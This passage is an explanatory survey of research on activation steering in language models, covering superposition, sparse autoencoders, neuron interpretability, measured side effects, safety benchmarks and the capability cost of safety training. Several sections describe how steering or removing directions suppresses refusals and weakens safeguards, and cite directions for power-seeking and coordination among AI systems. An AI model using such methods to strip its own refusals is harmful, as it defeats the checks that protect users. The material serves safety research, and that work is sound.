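Adding dimensions doesn't reduce overlap that reflects a real relation between two behaviours. Suppose, for example, that warmth consists of informality, reassurance and approval in equal parts, and sycophancy of approval, agreement and flattery in equal parts. Even if all five components are at right angles to each other, the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap by 1/3 because they share approval. This is about 21 times the accidental overlap in 4,096 dimensions.

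The standard correction removes the part of the warmth direction that lies along the sycophancy direction. The table shows how this changes each component, with the original amounts in the warmth direction set to 1.

| Component | Warmth | Warmth after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Informality | 1 | 1 |
| Reassurance | 1 | 1 |
| Approval | 1 | 2/3 |
| Agreement | 0 | −1/3 |
| Flattery | 0 | −1/3 |

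The corrected direction is at right angles to sycophancy, because 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. But steering along it still makes the model more approving, and offsets this by making the model less agreeable and less flattering. A test that gave one overall score for sycophancy might show no change, even though all three components of sycophancy had changed.

When Elhage and colleagues trained their network on features that tend to occur together, it stored them at right angles if it had enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions it placed them close together, and with fewer still it merged them into one direction that represented both. Once two features have merged, no change to the activations at that layer can affect one without the other. More dimensions could prevent the merger, so features that occur together in the training text don't have to overlap.

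### Why right angles at one layer are not enough

Even when two directions are perpendicular, meaning they don't overlap, later layers can mix their effects. Most language models rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. If the readings along two perpendicular directions are 3 and 4, the total length is 5, and rescaling to length 1 gives 0.6 and 0.8. If a developer first adds 5 along the first direction, the readings become 8 and 4, which rescale to 0.89 and 0.45. The second reading has nearly halved, although the developer added nothing along its direction. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) contains a short proof based on the same geometry. Among points on a sphere, a large value in one direction leaves less length for the others, so perpendicular readings can still depend on each other statistically.

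Later neurons also combine features. A neuron computes one number from the activations, and its output might be above zero only when the sum of two readings exceeds 1. For example, it could promote praise when the conversation is friendly and the user has asked for feedback. If friendliness is 0.2 and the request for feedback is 0.7, the output is zero. Raising friendliness to 0.8 increases the output to 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, and the model starts to praise the user's work.

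*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of mixing in real models, where intervening on one of two perpendicular directions changed how strongly the other appeared elsewhere in the network. The paper therefore proposes a stricter test, in which intervening on either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged throughout the network. The mixing may also explain why the almost perpendicular steering directions in the earlier case still changed each other's behaviours.

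### Searching for separate features

To change one feature among many overlapping ones, a developer needs its exact direction. Researchers have tried to find such directions with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained on a model's activations. An autoencoder turns the activations, a, into a much longer list of numbers called latents, f, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

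f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active latents, so most latents are zero for any given word. If this works, each latent matches one feature, and its column in W₂ gives the feature's direction.

The latents don't always match the features people have in mind. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe in *A is for Absorption* how a latent for mathematics in a small autoencoder may split into separate latents for algebra, geometry and so on in a larger one. They also found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and with a small l. Splitting is fairly harmless as long as the developer finds all the resulting latents.

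A problem that Chanin and colleagues call absorption is harder to notice. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B had a latent that activated on words starting with S, but not on the word "short". A second latent, specific to "short", carried the first-letter information instead. When they switched off that second latent, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short".

This happens because of the training penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one. Representing the word "short" with two separate latents takes an activation of 1 in each, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activations with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Training favours the combined latent because it has a lower penalty and reconstructs the activations equally well.

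Absorption can occur without any superposition. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but not when one of them occurred only alongside another. The team then found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers. Larger autoencoders and those with fewer active latents had more absorption, so making them larger is unlikely to solve the problem.

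Absorption makes an intervention both too narrow and too broad. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for flattery and another for praising code, and the code latent has absorbed part of the flattery latent. Switching off the flattery latent could leave the model still flattering programmers, and strengthening the code latent could make it more flattering in general.

### Evidence that neurons are less mixed

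Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because individual neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, including Cammarata, had misread such cases. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

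Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The small versions did not mix unrelated concepts the most, as would be expected if a shortage of neurons forced those concepts together.

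The essay's main evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

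In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes once it responds, whereas most earlier work had studied what makes it respond. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the model's shared activations. Shone and Dunlap interpreted this vector with the J-lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They also switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers.

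A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The first figure depends on the accuracy of the J-lens, the tool used to measure it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the J-lens averages over many positions in a text and that some of these positions add noise, which their improved version mostly discards.

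Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how many neurons matter at any moment in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest, though some had mixed roles.

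In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this test left untouched the expert sub-network that processes every token. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single token in the largest model could therefore mean explaining a great many neurons, even if each one is clear.

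*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The 90% estimate still needs an independent test, which inneratom-ai has promised.

### Changing neurons instead of directions

If unrelated concepts rarely share a neuron, developers could edit neurons and roughly predict what else would change. Strengthening the Titanic neuron might also make the model mention other voyages, a side effect they could anticipate and test for. For some narrow behaviours, developers may also need to edit only a manageable number of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched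 verbs to their subjects.

Even a neuron with one clear job can serve several purposes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Weakening this neuron to make the model forget the tool might also affect the model's answers about the Bible. The damage might be small, because they found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This suggests that a trait such as warmth, which appears in almost every sentence, would involve many more.

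Even if every neuron had exactly one job, the activations they share would still have superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total, and they all add their outputs to the same 4,096 numbers. There are far more output vectors than dimensions, so the vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. If the vectors' meanings stay roughly the same across layers, the neurons really are sharing one space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard interference in a network's weights as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than how it produced one answer.

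In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the output vectors of chosen neurons for steering. These vectors changed behaviour about as well as directions found by training, and they needed no labelled examples. This makes steering directions easier to obtain but doesn't make them more selective. Even if each neuron had a single function, approval would still be part of both warmth and sycophancy.

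## Steering one behaviour while measuring sixty-six others

Overlapping directions explain how steering can cause side effects. To find out how many it causes in real models and how large they are, Ong and colleagues steered three small open models towards one behaviour at a time and scored the answers on 67 behaviours. The models were Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours ranged from humour and empathy to fixing a bug with the smallest possible change.

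### How the measurement worked

For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one called for the behaviour and the other suppressed it. The team recorded the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, subtracted one from the other, averaged the differences over all the pairs and scaled the result to length one. While the model wrote, they added this direction, v, at one middle layer for every token:

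h′ = h + αn̄v

Here n̄ is the average length of the activations at that layer, so α = 0.02 means a push 2% as long as the average activation. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 directions on each Gemma model and for 47 on Qwen. The team counted side effects only for those directions, but measured them on all the behaviours.

Many behaviours cannot appear in some conversations. A model's poem, for example, doesn't show how it fixes bugs. Ong and colleagues therefore took prompts from six contexts: ambiguous requests (such as "Book me a flight"), coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. Each context had 16 prompts. For each of 67 directions, the model answered every prompt four times at each of five strengths, which produced more than 128,000 answers per model. Ong and colleagues limited the strengths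 for each direction to the range in which the text stayed coherent.

Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually on a scale of 1 to 4. The team averaged the four possible ratings, weighting each by the probability Gemma gave it, so a score could change by a small fraction of a point.

They then fitted a straight line to the scores and calculated the side effect by multiplying the line's slope by the width of the range of strengths. Suppose that steering towards initiative at strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 gives average scores of 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 for the use of examples (invented numbers). The slope is 20 points per unit of strength and the range is 0.04 wide, so the side effect is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 points.

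### How common the side effects were

On average, steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on 22 to 33 of the sixty-six others, or 33% to 50% of the pairs, depending on the model. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. This is the difference between the strongest suppression and the strongest amplification, so a developer who went from no steering to full positive strength would typically see about half of it.

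The number of side effects varied widely with the behaviour being steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative, which means making suggestions the user didn't ask for, changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. The table shows some of the largest effects in that model.

| Steered towards | Behaviour that changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
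| Initiative | Giving examples | +0.91 |
| Minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Minimal answers | Initiative | −0.90 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

All five fit one pattern, in which some directions make the model give more explanation, examples and unrequested advice, while others make it terse. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the side effects in each of the three models. It resembles the trade-off in the style-word study, where asking for concise replies made them seem less expert.

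A judge that favours long answers could produce a similar pattern, but length explains only part of it. A calculation based on how much each direction lengthened the answers, and how sensitive each score was to length, explained 11% to 19% of the variance. The pattern also remained after Ong and colleagues statistically removed the judge's usual response to length. The steered answers seem to be longer partly because they contain more explanations and examples.

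The pattern is also less complete than it looks from the 64% figure, because a few very large effects contribute much of the variance. For 43% to 50% of the significant side effects, most of the change came from something other than elaboration. This was especially true of safety behaviours on the Gemma models, so a developer who corrected for elaboration would still have to check those behaviours separately.

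The scores depend heavily on AI judges. A second judge, from the Qwen family, ranked a subset of the answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. The check against human judgment was weaker. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours, starting from drafts written by an AI, and the judge reached the agreed standard on only four, including empathy and analogies. A different judge would probably still find widespread side effects, but the figure for any one pair might change.

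### Why side effects differ in each direction

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Ong and colleagues found effects with opposite signs like these in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the judge scores thoroughness by an answer's amount of detail, and disclosure of uncertainty by its number of caveats. Steering towards thoroughness adds 3 units of detail and 1 caveat, because a thorough answer also covers the doubtful points. Steering towards disclosure adds 2 caveats but removes 1 unit of detail, because the model stops elaborating on things it isn't sure of. Steering towards thoroughness therefore raises the disclosure score by 1, while steering towards disclosure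 lowers the thoroughness score by 1.

Researchers often try to predict side effects from the cosine between two steering directions. In the example, the directions are (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and their cosine is −0.14. The cosine is the same whichever direction comes first, so it predicts a slight fall in both cases, which is wrong for the first. Any other measure of similarity also gives the same value in either order, so when the two effects have opposite signs, one of the predictions must be wrong.

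Cosine was also a poor predictor of side effects on the real data. It explained at most 19% of the variance for behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%.

This matters for a common safety check, in which developers compare a new steering direction with the model's refusal direction and take a low cosine as a sign that the steering is safe. In all three models, the correlation between this cosine and the measured effect on refusal was close to zero and slightly negative. Earlier studies cited by Ong and colleagues found that steering towards harmless-looking goals can weaken a model's safeguards, so developers need to test refusals directly.

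### What random directions suggest about overlap

Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible reason for side effects, but stress that they haven't tested it. If the cause were accidental overlap between unrelated features, a random direction should disturb behaviour about as much as a real steering direction of the same strength.

Ong and colleagues found that steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the median significant side effect, even though the steering was 7.5 times as strong as usual. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for formality, politeness and sentiment. In a test with ten random directions, adding a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector changed its effect by only 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations on average. That test compared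 how well steering worked but didn't measure side effects.

The side effects are also regular, which is further evidence that they are not accidental. Accidental overlaps should differ from model to model, but the trade-off between elaboration and terseness appeared in all three models. The side effects in each model also followed only about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 when the figures were shuffled.

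Accidental overlap therefore seems unlikely to cause most of the side effects, but the test with random directions has two weaknesses. It covered only six entries in the table of effects, with one random seed. Random directions may also miss the part of the space where the model represents most behaviours. If that part has only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, for example, the typical accidental overlap within it is 1/√100 = 0.1 instead of 0.016, and a random direction in the full space lies mostly outside it. A better test would draw random directions from the region where the model's activations fall when it processes ordinary text.

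The results also don't rule out superposition of related features, such as those that often occur together in text. *PERSONA* gives this sort of explanation for the link between nervousness and carelessness, since descriptions of anxious people often mention poor attention or clumsiness.

### Forecasting which behaviours will change

Measuring every side effect takes about 128,000 steered answers per model. Ong and colleagues therefore tried to predict the side effects from at most about 2,000 unsteered answers.

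1. They recorded the activations for each ordinary answer at two layers, the one where steering would happen and another four to five layers later. The judge scored the answers on all 67 behaviours.
2. For each behaviour, they fitted a probe, r, which is a list of weights that predicts the judge's score from the later activations.
3. They fitted a matrix, W, that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
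4. They multiplied the steering direction by W to estimate how the push would look at the later layer.
5. They compared the result with the probe for each of the other behaviours.

The forecast for the effect of behaviour i on behaviour j is

(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

A positive result means that the steering should strengthen behaviour j, and a larger number means a larger expected effect. Swapping the two behaviours can change the result, because the formula uses the steering direction of one and the probe of the other. In the thoroughness example, with no change between layers, the formula gives (3, 1)·(0, 1) = 1 one way and (−1, 2)·(1, 0) = −1 the other, both with the correct sign.

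For the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the predicted direction of change was correct 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction was correct 50% to 58% of the time.

However, ordinary cosine similarity was almost as accurate, at 66%, 75% and 67% for its own largest predictions. When Ong and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs that both could score, the new one was 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Cosine can do this well despite the asymmetry because most pairs don't have effects with opposite signs. The new method has a clearer advantage in ranking behaviours from the largest expected rise to the largest fall. For a new steering direction, its ranking correlated with the measured one at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. The new method also works for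 behaviours that have no usable steering direction.

A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but not to rule out tests, because the top tenth of predictions contained only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects. For the large effects that were among those predictions, the predicted sign was right at least 90% of the time.

If a developer already has measurements for other directions in the same model, the forecast is less accurate than a simpler method, which ranks behaviours by how much they usually change, whatever the steering. Typically, between two and three of the top five behaviours in this ranking were among the most affected, compared with one or two for the forecast. Some behaviours change easily, and the identity of the affected behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, compared with 5% to 15% for the identity of the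 steered behaviour.

### Side effects on safety tests

Most of the 67 behaviours concern how a model answers. SteeringSafety, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues accepted at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, focuses on safety. It covers nine areas with 18 sets of test questions. The team used five steering methods on three small models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, to reduce refusals, two kinds of false statement and two kinds of bias. After each change, they also tested the areas they hadn't tried to alter.

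The benchmark measures success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = (score after − score before)/(1 − score before)

A rise in the steered behaviour's score from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5 because it is half of the possible remaining increase, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as 0.125. The measure of side effects has no such adjustment, so a change of 0.1 counts the same wherever it starts.

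Side effects were largest for social behaviours and moral and political judgments. These effects averaged more than 10 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 on the other two models, while reasoning changed by less than 2 points in every case. The largest drop in any social behaviour was 76%. Suppressing refusals worsened moral judgments by up to 26%, though Qwen's moral judgments hardly changed.

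Some side effects went in opposite directions in different models. When Siu and colleagues steered against false statements, Gemma agreed more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones. The shifts range from 28% left to 25% right in the latest version of the paper, and from 19% left to 21% right in the conference abstract. Either way, a developer can't assume that a side effect found in one model will appear in another.

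Side effects also depend on the steering method. On Llama, two methods reduced unsupported claims, but one also reduced the related problem of contradicting a document supplied by the user, while the other made it worse. A table of side effects like Ong and colleagues' therefore describes particular directions in a particular model, and a developer who finds a new direction for the same behaviour has to measure the side effects again.

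Siu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing effectiveness by side effects, but this ratio can be high even for a method that does little. One method had ratios above 7 for reducing bias on Gemma and Qwen, although no method achieved a fifth of the possible improvement there. Developers need to see effectiveness and side effects separately, as they did with the rewriting model that had few side effects because it often left the text unchanged.

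### Behaviours with wide influence

Some behaviours may affect many others because they act closer to a decision that the others share. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied this mainly with five categories of request that a model might refuse, including copyright violations and deception. They removed the directions associated with one category and measured how much the model's preference for refusing changed in the others. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average change in the other categories was 91% to 96% as large as the change in the targeted one.

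Often, one category of request strongly affected another but was little affected by it. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the directions for deceptive requests had a large effect on refusals of violent or sexual requests, but removing the directions for those requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones. Sharma and colleagues call the influential categories upstream. Overlap between two categories showed whether they could affect each other but poorly predicted how strongly. The effects were usually strongest when the categories overlapped and the removed directions were also close to those that tracked the final choice between refusing and complying.

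Some of this influence comes from the design of the experiment. All five categories end in the same choice, to refuse or comply, and the team found the directions for each by contrasting an instruction to comply with an instruction to follow safety rules. They removed the shared refuse-or-comply component when measuring overlap but kept it in the directions used for the intervention, so an intervention on one category was likely to affect the rest. Removing random directions had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, but this is weak evidence about accidental overlap, because taking one or two random directions out of thousands removes almost nothing.

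In Ong and colleagues' figures, the size of a side effect depended more on the affected behaviour than on the steered one, which suggests that upstream behaviours matter less across a wider range of behaviours. The two studies could both be right, because refusals of different requests share an obvious final decision, unlike behaviours such as humour and careful debugging.

### Making the directions perpendicular

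In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested perpendicular directions on the Big Five personality traits in a Llama and a Mistral model. They steered the models towards and away from each trait, using the original directions and several corrected versions, and an AI judge scored all five traits from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in score between steering towards and away from a trait in the Llama model, for the intended trait and for the other trait that changed most.

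| Intended trait | Original directions | Perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness +2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness +2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 |

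On average, the correction reduced the largest side effect by only 7%, from 3.08 to 2.86 points, leaving it nearly as large as the intended change. In the Mistral model, the reduction was about 15%. However, the steering was strong, and the largest possible difference on this scale is 4 points, so the correction might have helped more with weaker steering.

Making the directions perpendicular also reduced the text's fluency, from 5.0 to about 4.4 when Bhandari and colleagues steered towards openness and from 3.8 to 2.8 when they steered away from it. They took the original figures, 5.0 and 3.8, from their group's earlier study, *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, so the two sets of measurements may not be fully comparable. In that study, the directions for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, so making them perpendicular removes a large part that they share.

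In the thoroughness example, the remedy makes the side effect worse. Removing the part of (3, 1) that lies along (−1, 2) gives (2.8, 1.4), which is perpendicular to (−1, 2), but steering with it adds 1.4 caveats instead of 1. To leave disclosure unchanged, the developer would have to make the thoroughness direction perpendicular to the probe for disclosure, which gives (3, 0). In a real model, this would work only if the probe were accurate and the correction allowed for the later layers. Ong and colleagues used their probes to forecast side effects but not to remove them, and found that probe errors caused most of the forecast error.

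Perpendicular directions are more useful for steering several traits at once. Adding two overlapping directions pushes the activations too far along the part they share. Ogasawara and colleagues found a cosine of 0.87 between the directions for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems. If each has length one, their sum has length √(2 + 2 × 0.87) = 1.93, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular directions. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) learns the directions one after another to reduce this interference. The steered model's text stayed coherent at strengths where adding separately learned directions made it incoherent.

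Ogasawara and colleagues also tried setting a trait to a chosen level instead of pushing every activation by the same amount:

h′ = h + (t − v·h)v

Here t is the target level, and v·h is the current level. If the target is 4, text at level 1 moves by 3 and text at level 3.5 moves by 0.5. This should avoid overshooting when a reply is already warm. But in the paper's test of raising warmth while reducing sycophancy, this method scored only one point higher on warmth than an ordinary push along separated directions.

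### Choosing a less disruptive push

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, keep the steering direction but change how the activations move towards it. They fix the length of the activations and the cosine they should have with the steering direction after the change. Many points meet both conditions, and the method looks for the one with the lowest expected disturbance to other features:

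damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

Here h is the original activation vector, x is the new one, and Σ records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction. For example, if Σ gives one direction a weight of 9 and another a weight of 1, moving one unit along the first counts nine times as much as moving one unit along the second. The method therefore tends to change the activation along directions that ordinary text seldom uses.

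In tests on a safety-related behaviour, the method achieved the same intended effect as adding the steering vector while keeping accuracy up to 20% higher. Most of this benefit seems to come from keeping the length of the activations fixed. A simpler method, which rotates the activations directly towards the steering direction without changing their length, did almost as well.

| Model | Accuracy with simple rotation | Accuracy with the new method |
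|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88% | 72.17% |

The intended effect was also similar, differing by about two percentage points or less. Each of the six accuracy tests had only 100 questions, so these results don't show a clear advantage for the more complicated method.

Nguyen and colleagues report that their damage measure correlated with accuracy more strongly than −0.9 on all six tests. But they varied the damage mainly by changing the strength of the steering, and stronger steering tends to raise damage and lower accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the measure can identify the better of two equally strong interventions.

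The tests also mainly cover knowledge and reasoning, not the social behaviours that were among the most affected in SteeringSafety. The method might protect those behaviours too, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure them.

### Steering only when a condition is met

Conditional steering uses the same steering direction but applies it only to certain prompts. The program compares each prompt's activations with a second stored direction, which represents the relevant kind of request, and steers the model only if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.

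Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with two methods that steer on every prompt. The first excluded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. The second had no such limit, which made steering more effective on refusals and false statements but often more than doubled the side effects. For refusals, conditional steering was as effective as the unlimited method, with side effects close to those of the limited one. For false statements, it was usually the most effective of the three and had few side effects.

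Conditional steering didn't work well for bias because the prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones. The condition could not reliably distinguish them, so steering switched on when it should have stayed off. Side effects can be serious even when the condition works better. Llama-3.1-8B showed more explicit bias and made worse moral judgments after conditional steering against false statements that contradict a supplied text.

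The benefit of conditional steering depends on how often it switches on for unrelated prompts. If steering lowers accuracy by 5 points whenever it is on, and it switches on for 10% of unrelated prompts, average accuracy across all unrelated prompts falls by 0.5 points. But accuracy on the steered prompts still falls by the full 5 points. If a developer wants the model to be warmer in every conversation, steering is always on, so conditional steering has the same side effects as ordinary steering.

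## What safety training costs in capability

Developers can limit steering to certain prompts, but they make models safe mainly by training them, which changes the weights behind every answer. Researchers call the capability lost in this way the alignment tax, or safety tax. To measure it, they test the model twice:

tax = score before safety training − score after it

If the score rises, the tax is negative. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that this sometimes happens, and that in other cases developers can recover part of the loss.

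The subtraction measures the tax only if safety training is the only difference between the two models. Comparisons of released models don't meet this condition. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested two versions of the open model OLMo 3. The version trained to reason gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of harmful requests, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary version, but the two also had different training data and objectives. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares models from the same company. The correlation between capability and safety was positive in some companies and negative in others, with an average near zero. This doesn't show that safety training doesn't reduce capability, because a newer model can be both safer and more capable for unrelated reasons.

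The questions, prompts, marking and length limits have to be the same before and after safety training. Further training of any kind can weaken some of a model's skills. In one case, training on ordinary conversations lowered accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. A good study therefore also trains a copy of the model on something other than safety. The choice of starting model matters too, because many studies start from a model that its developer has already made fairly safe, and so measure only the capability lost by making it safer still.

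### From InstructGPT to weight averaging

OpenAI encountered this problem in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. After training on human preferences, the model did worse on some public language tests, though *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) describes the losses as minimal. OpenAI reduced them by mixing pretraining text into the preference training, so that the model continued training on its original task. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes more computing and that the developer has to find the right mixture.

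Lin and colleagues studied the tax more systematically in 2024. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and the best remedy they tested was to merge the models from before and after training:

merged weight = (1 − λ) × old weight + λ × new weight

With λ = 0.5, a weight that training moved from 0.2 to 0.6 ends up at 0.4. This restores some of the general ability that was lost, but it can also undo some of the safety training.

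### Larger losses in reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found much larger losses in reasoning models. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen-32B that other researchers had trained to reason. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the reasoning is long and differs from question to question.

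The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), postgraduate science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The last column shows how often the model gave harmful answers to a set of 1,000 harmful questions.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
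| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse on all three tests than it had been before it learned to reason. SafeChain cost 7 points on average and halved the harmful answers. (AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% means three more wrong answers and could be due to chance.)

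The table also shows that reasoning training made the model much less safe. Latif and colleagues found a smaller effect without retraining. When they switched on the thinking mode of four Qwen3 models, the share of unsafe answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

Some of the damage from DirectRefusal may come from its fixed one-sentence working rather than from learning to refuse. A model trained on a thousand such examples may start to write short working for everything, including mathematics. Huang and colleagues didn't report whether the model's working on the mathematics problems became shorter.

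Gains in safety also didn't always match losses in reasoning. Another model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain, yet its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, from DeepSeek, lost only 1 point, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so Huang and colleagues suggested that a model loses less reasoning ability when the examples resemble its own writing.

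Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having the model reword the safety examples before it was trained on them. They used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above.

| Version | Average reasoning accuracy | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Trained on DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% |
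| Trained on reworded DirectRefusal | 48.7% | 96.3% |

Rewording avoided about three quarters of the loss but lowered safety by 3 points. It may have helped partly because it replaced the fixed sentence with longer or more varied reasoning. With another dataset, STAR-1, rewording recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost.

Training on just ten examples from DirectRefusal was also enough to make the model start refusing, raising its safety score to 89.3%, while reasoning accuracy fell as the number of examples grew. In another run, Xie and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights on the reworded examples. The safety score reached 98.7%, and reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly higher than before. Safety training therefore does not have to cause a large loss of reasoning accuracy, at least on these tests.

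### The newest measurements

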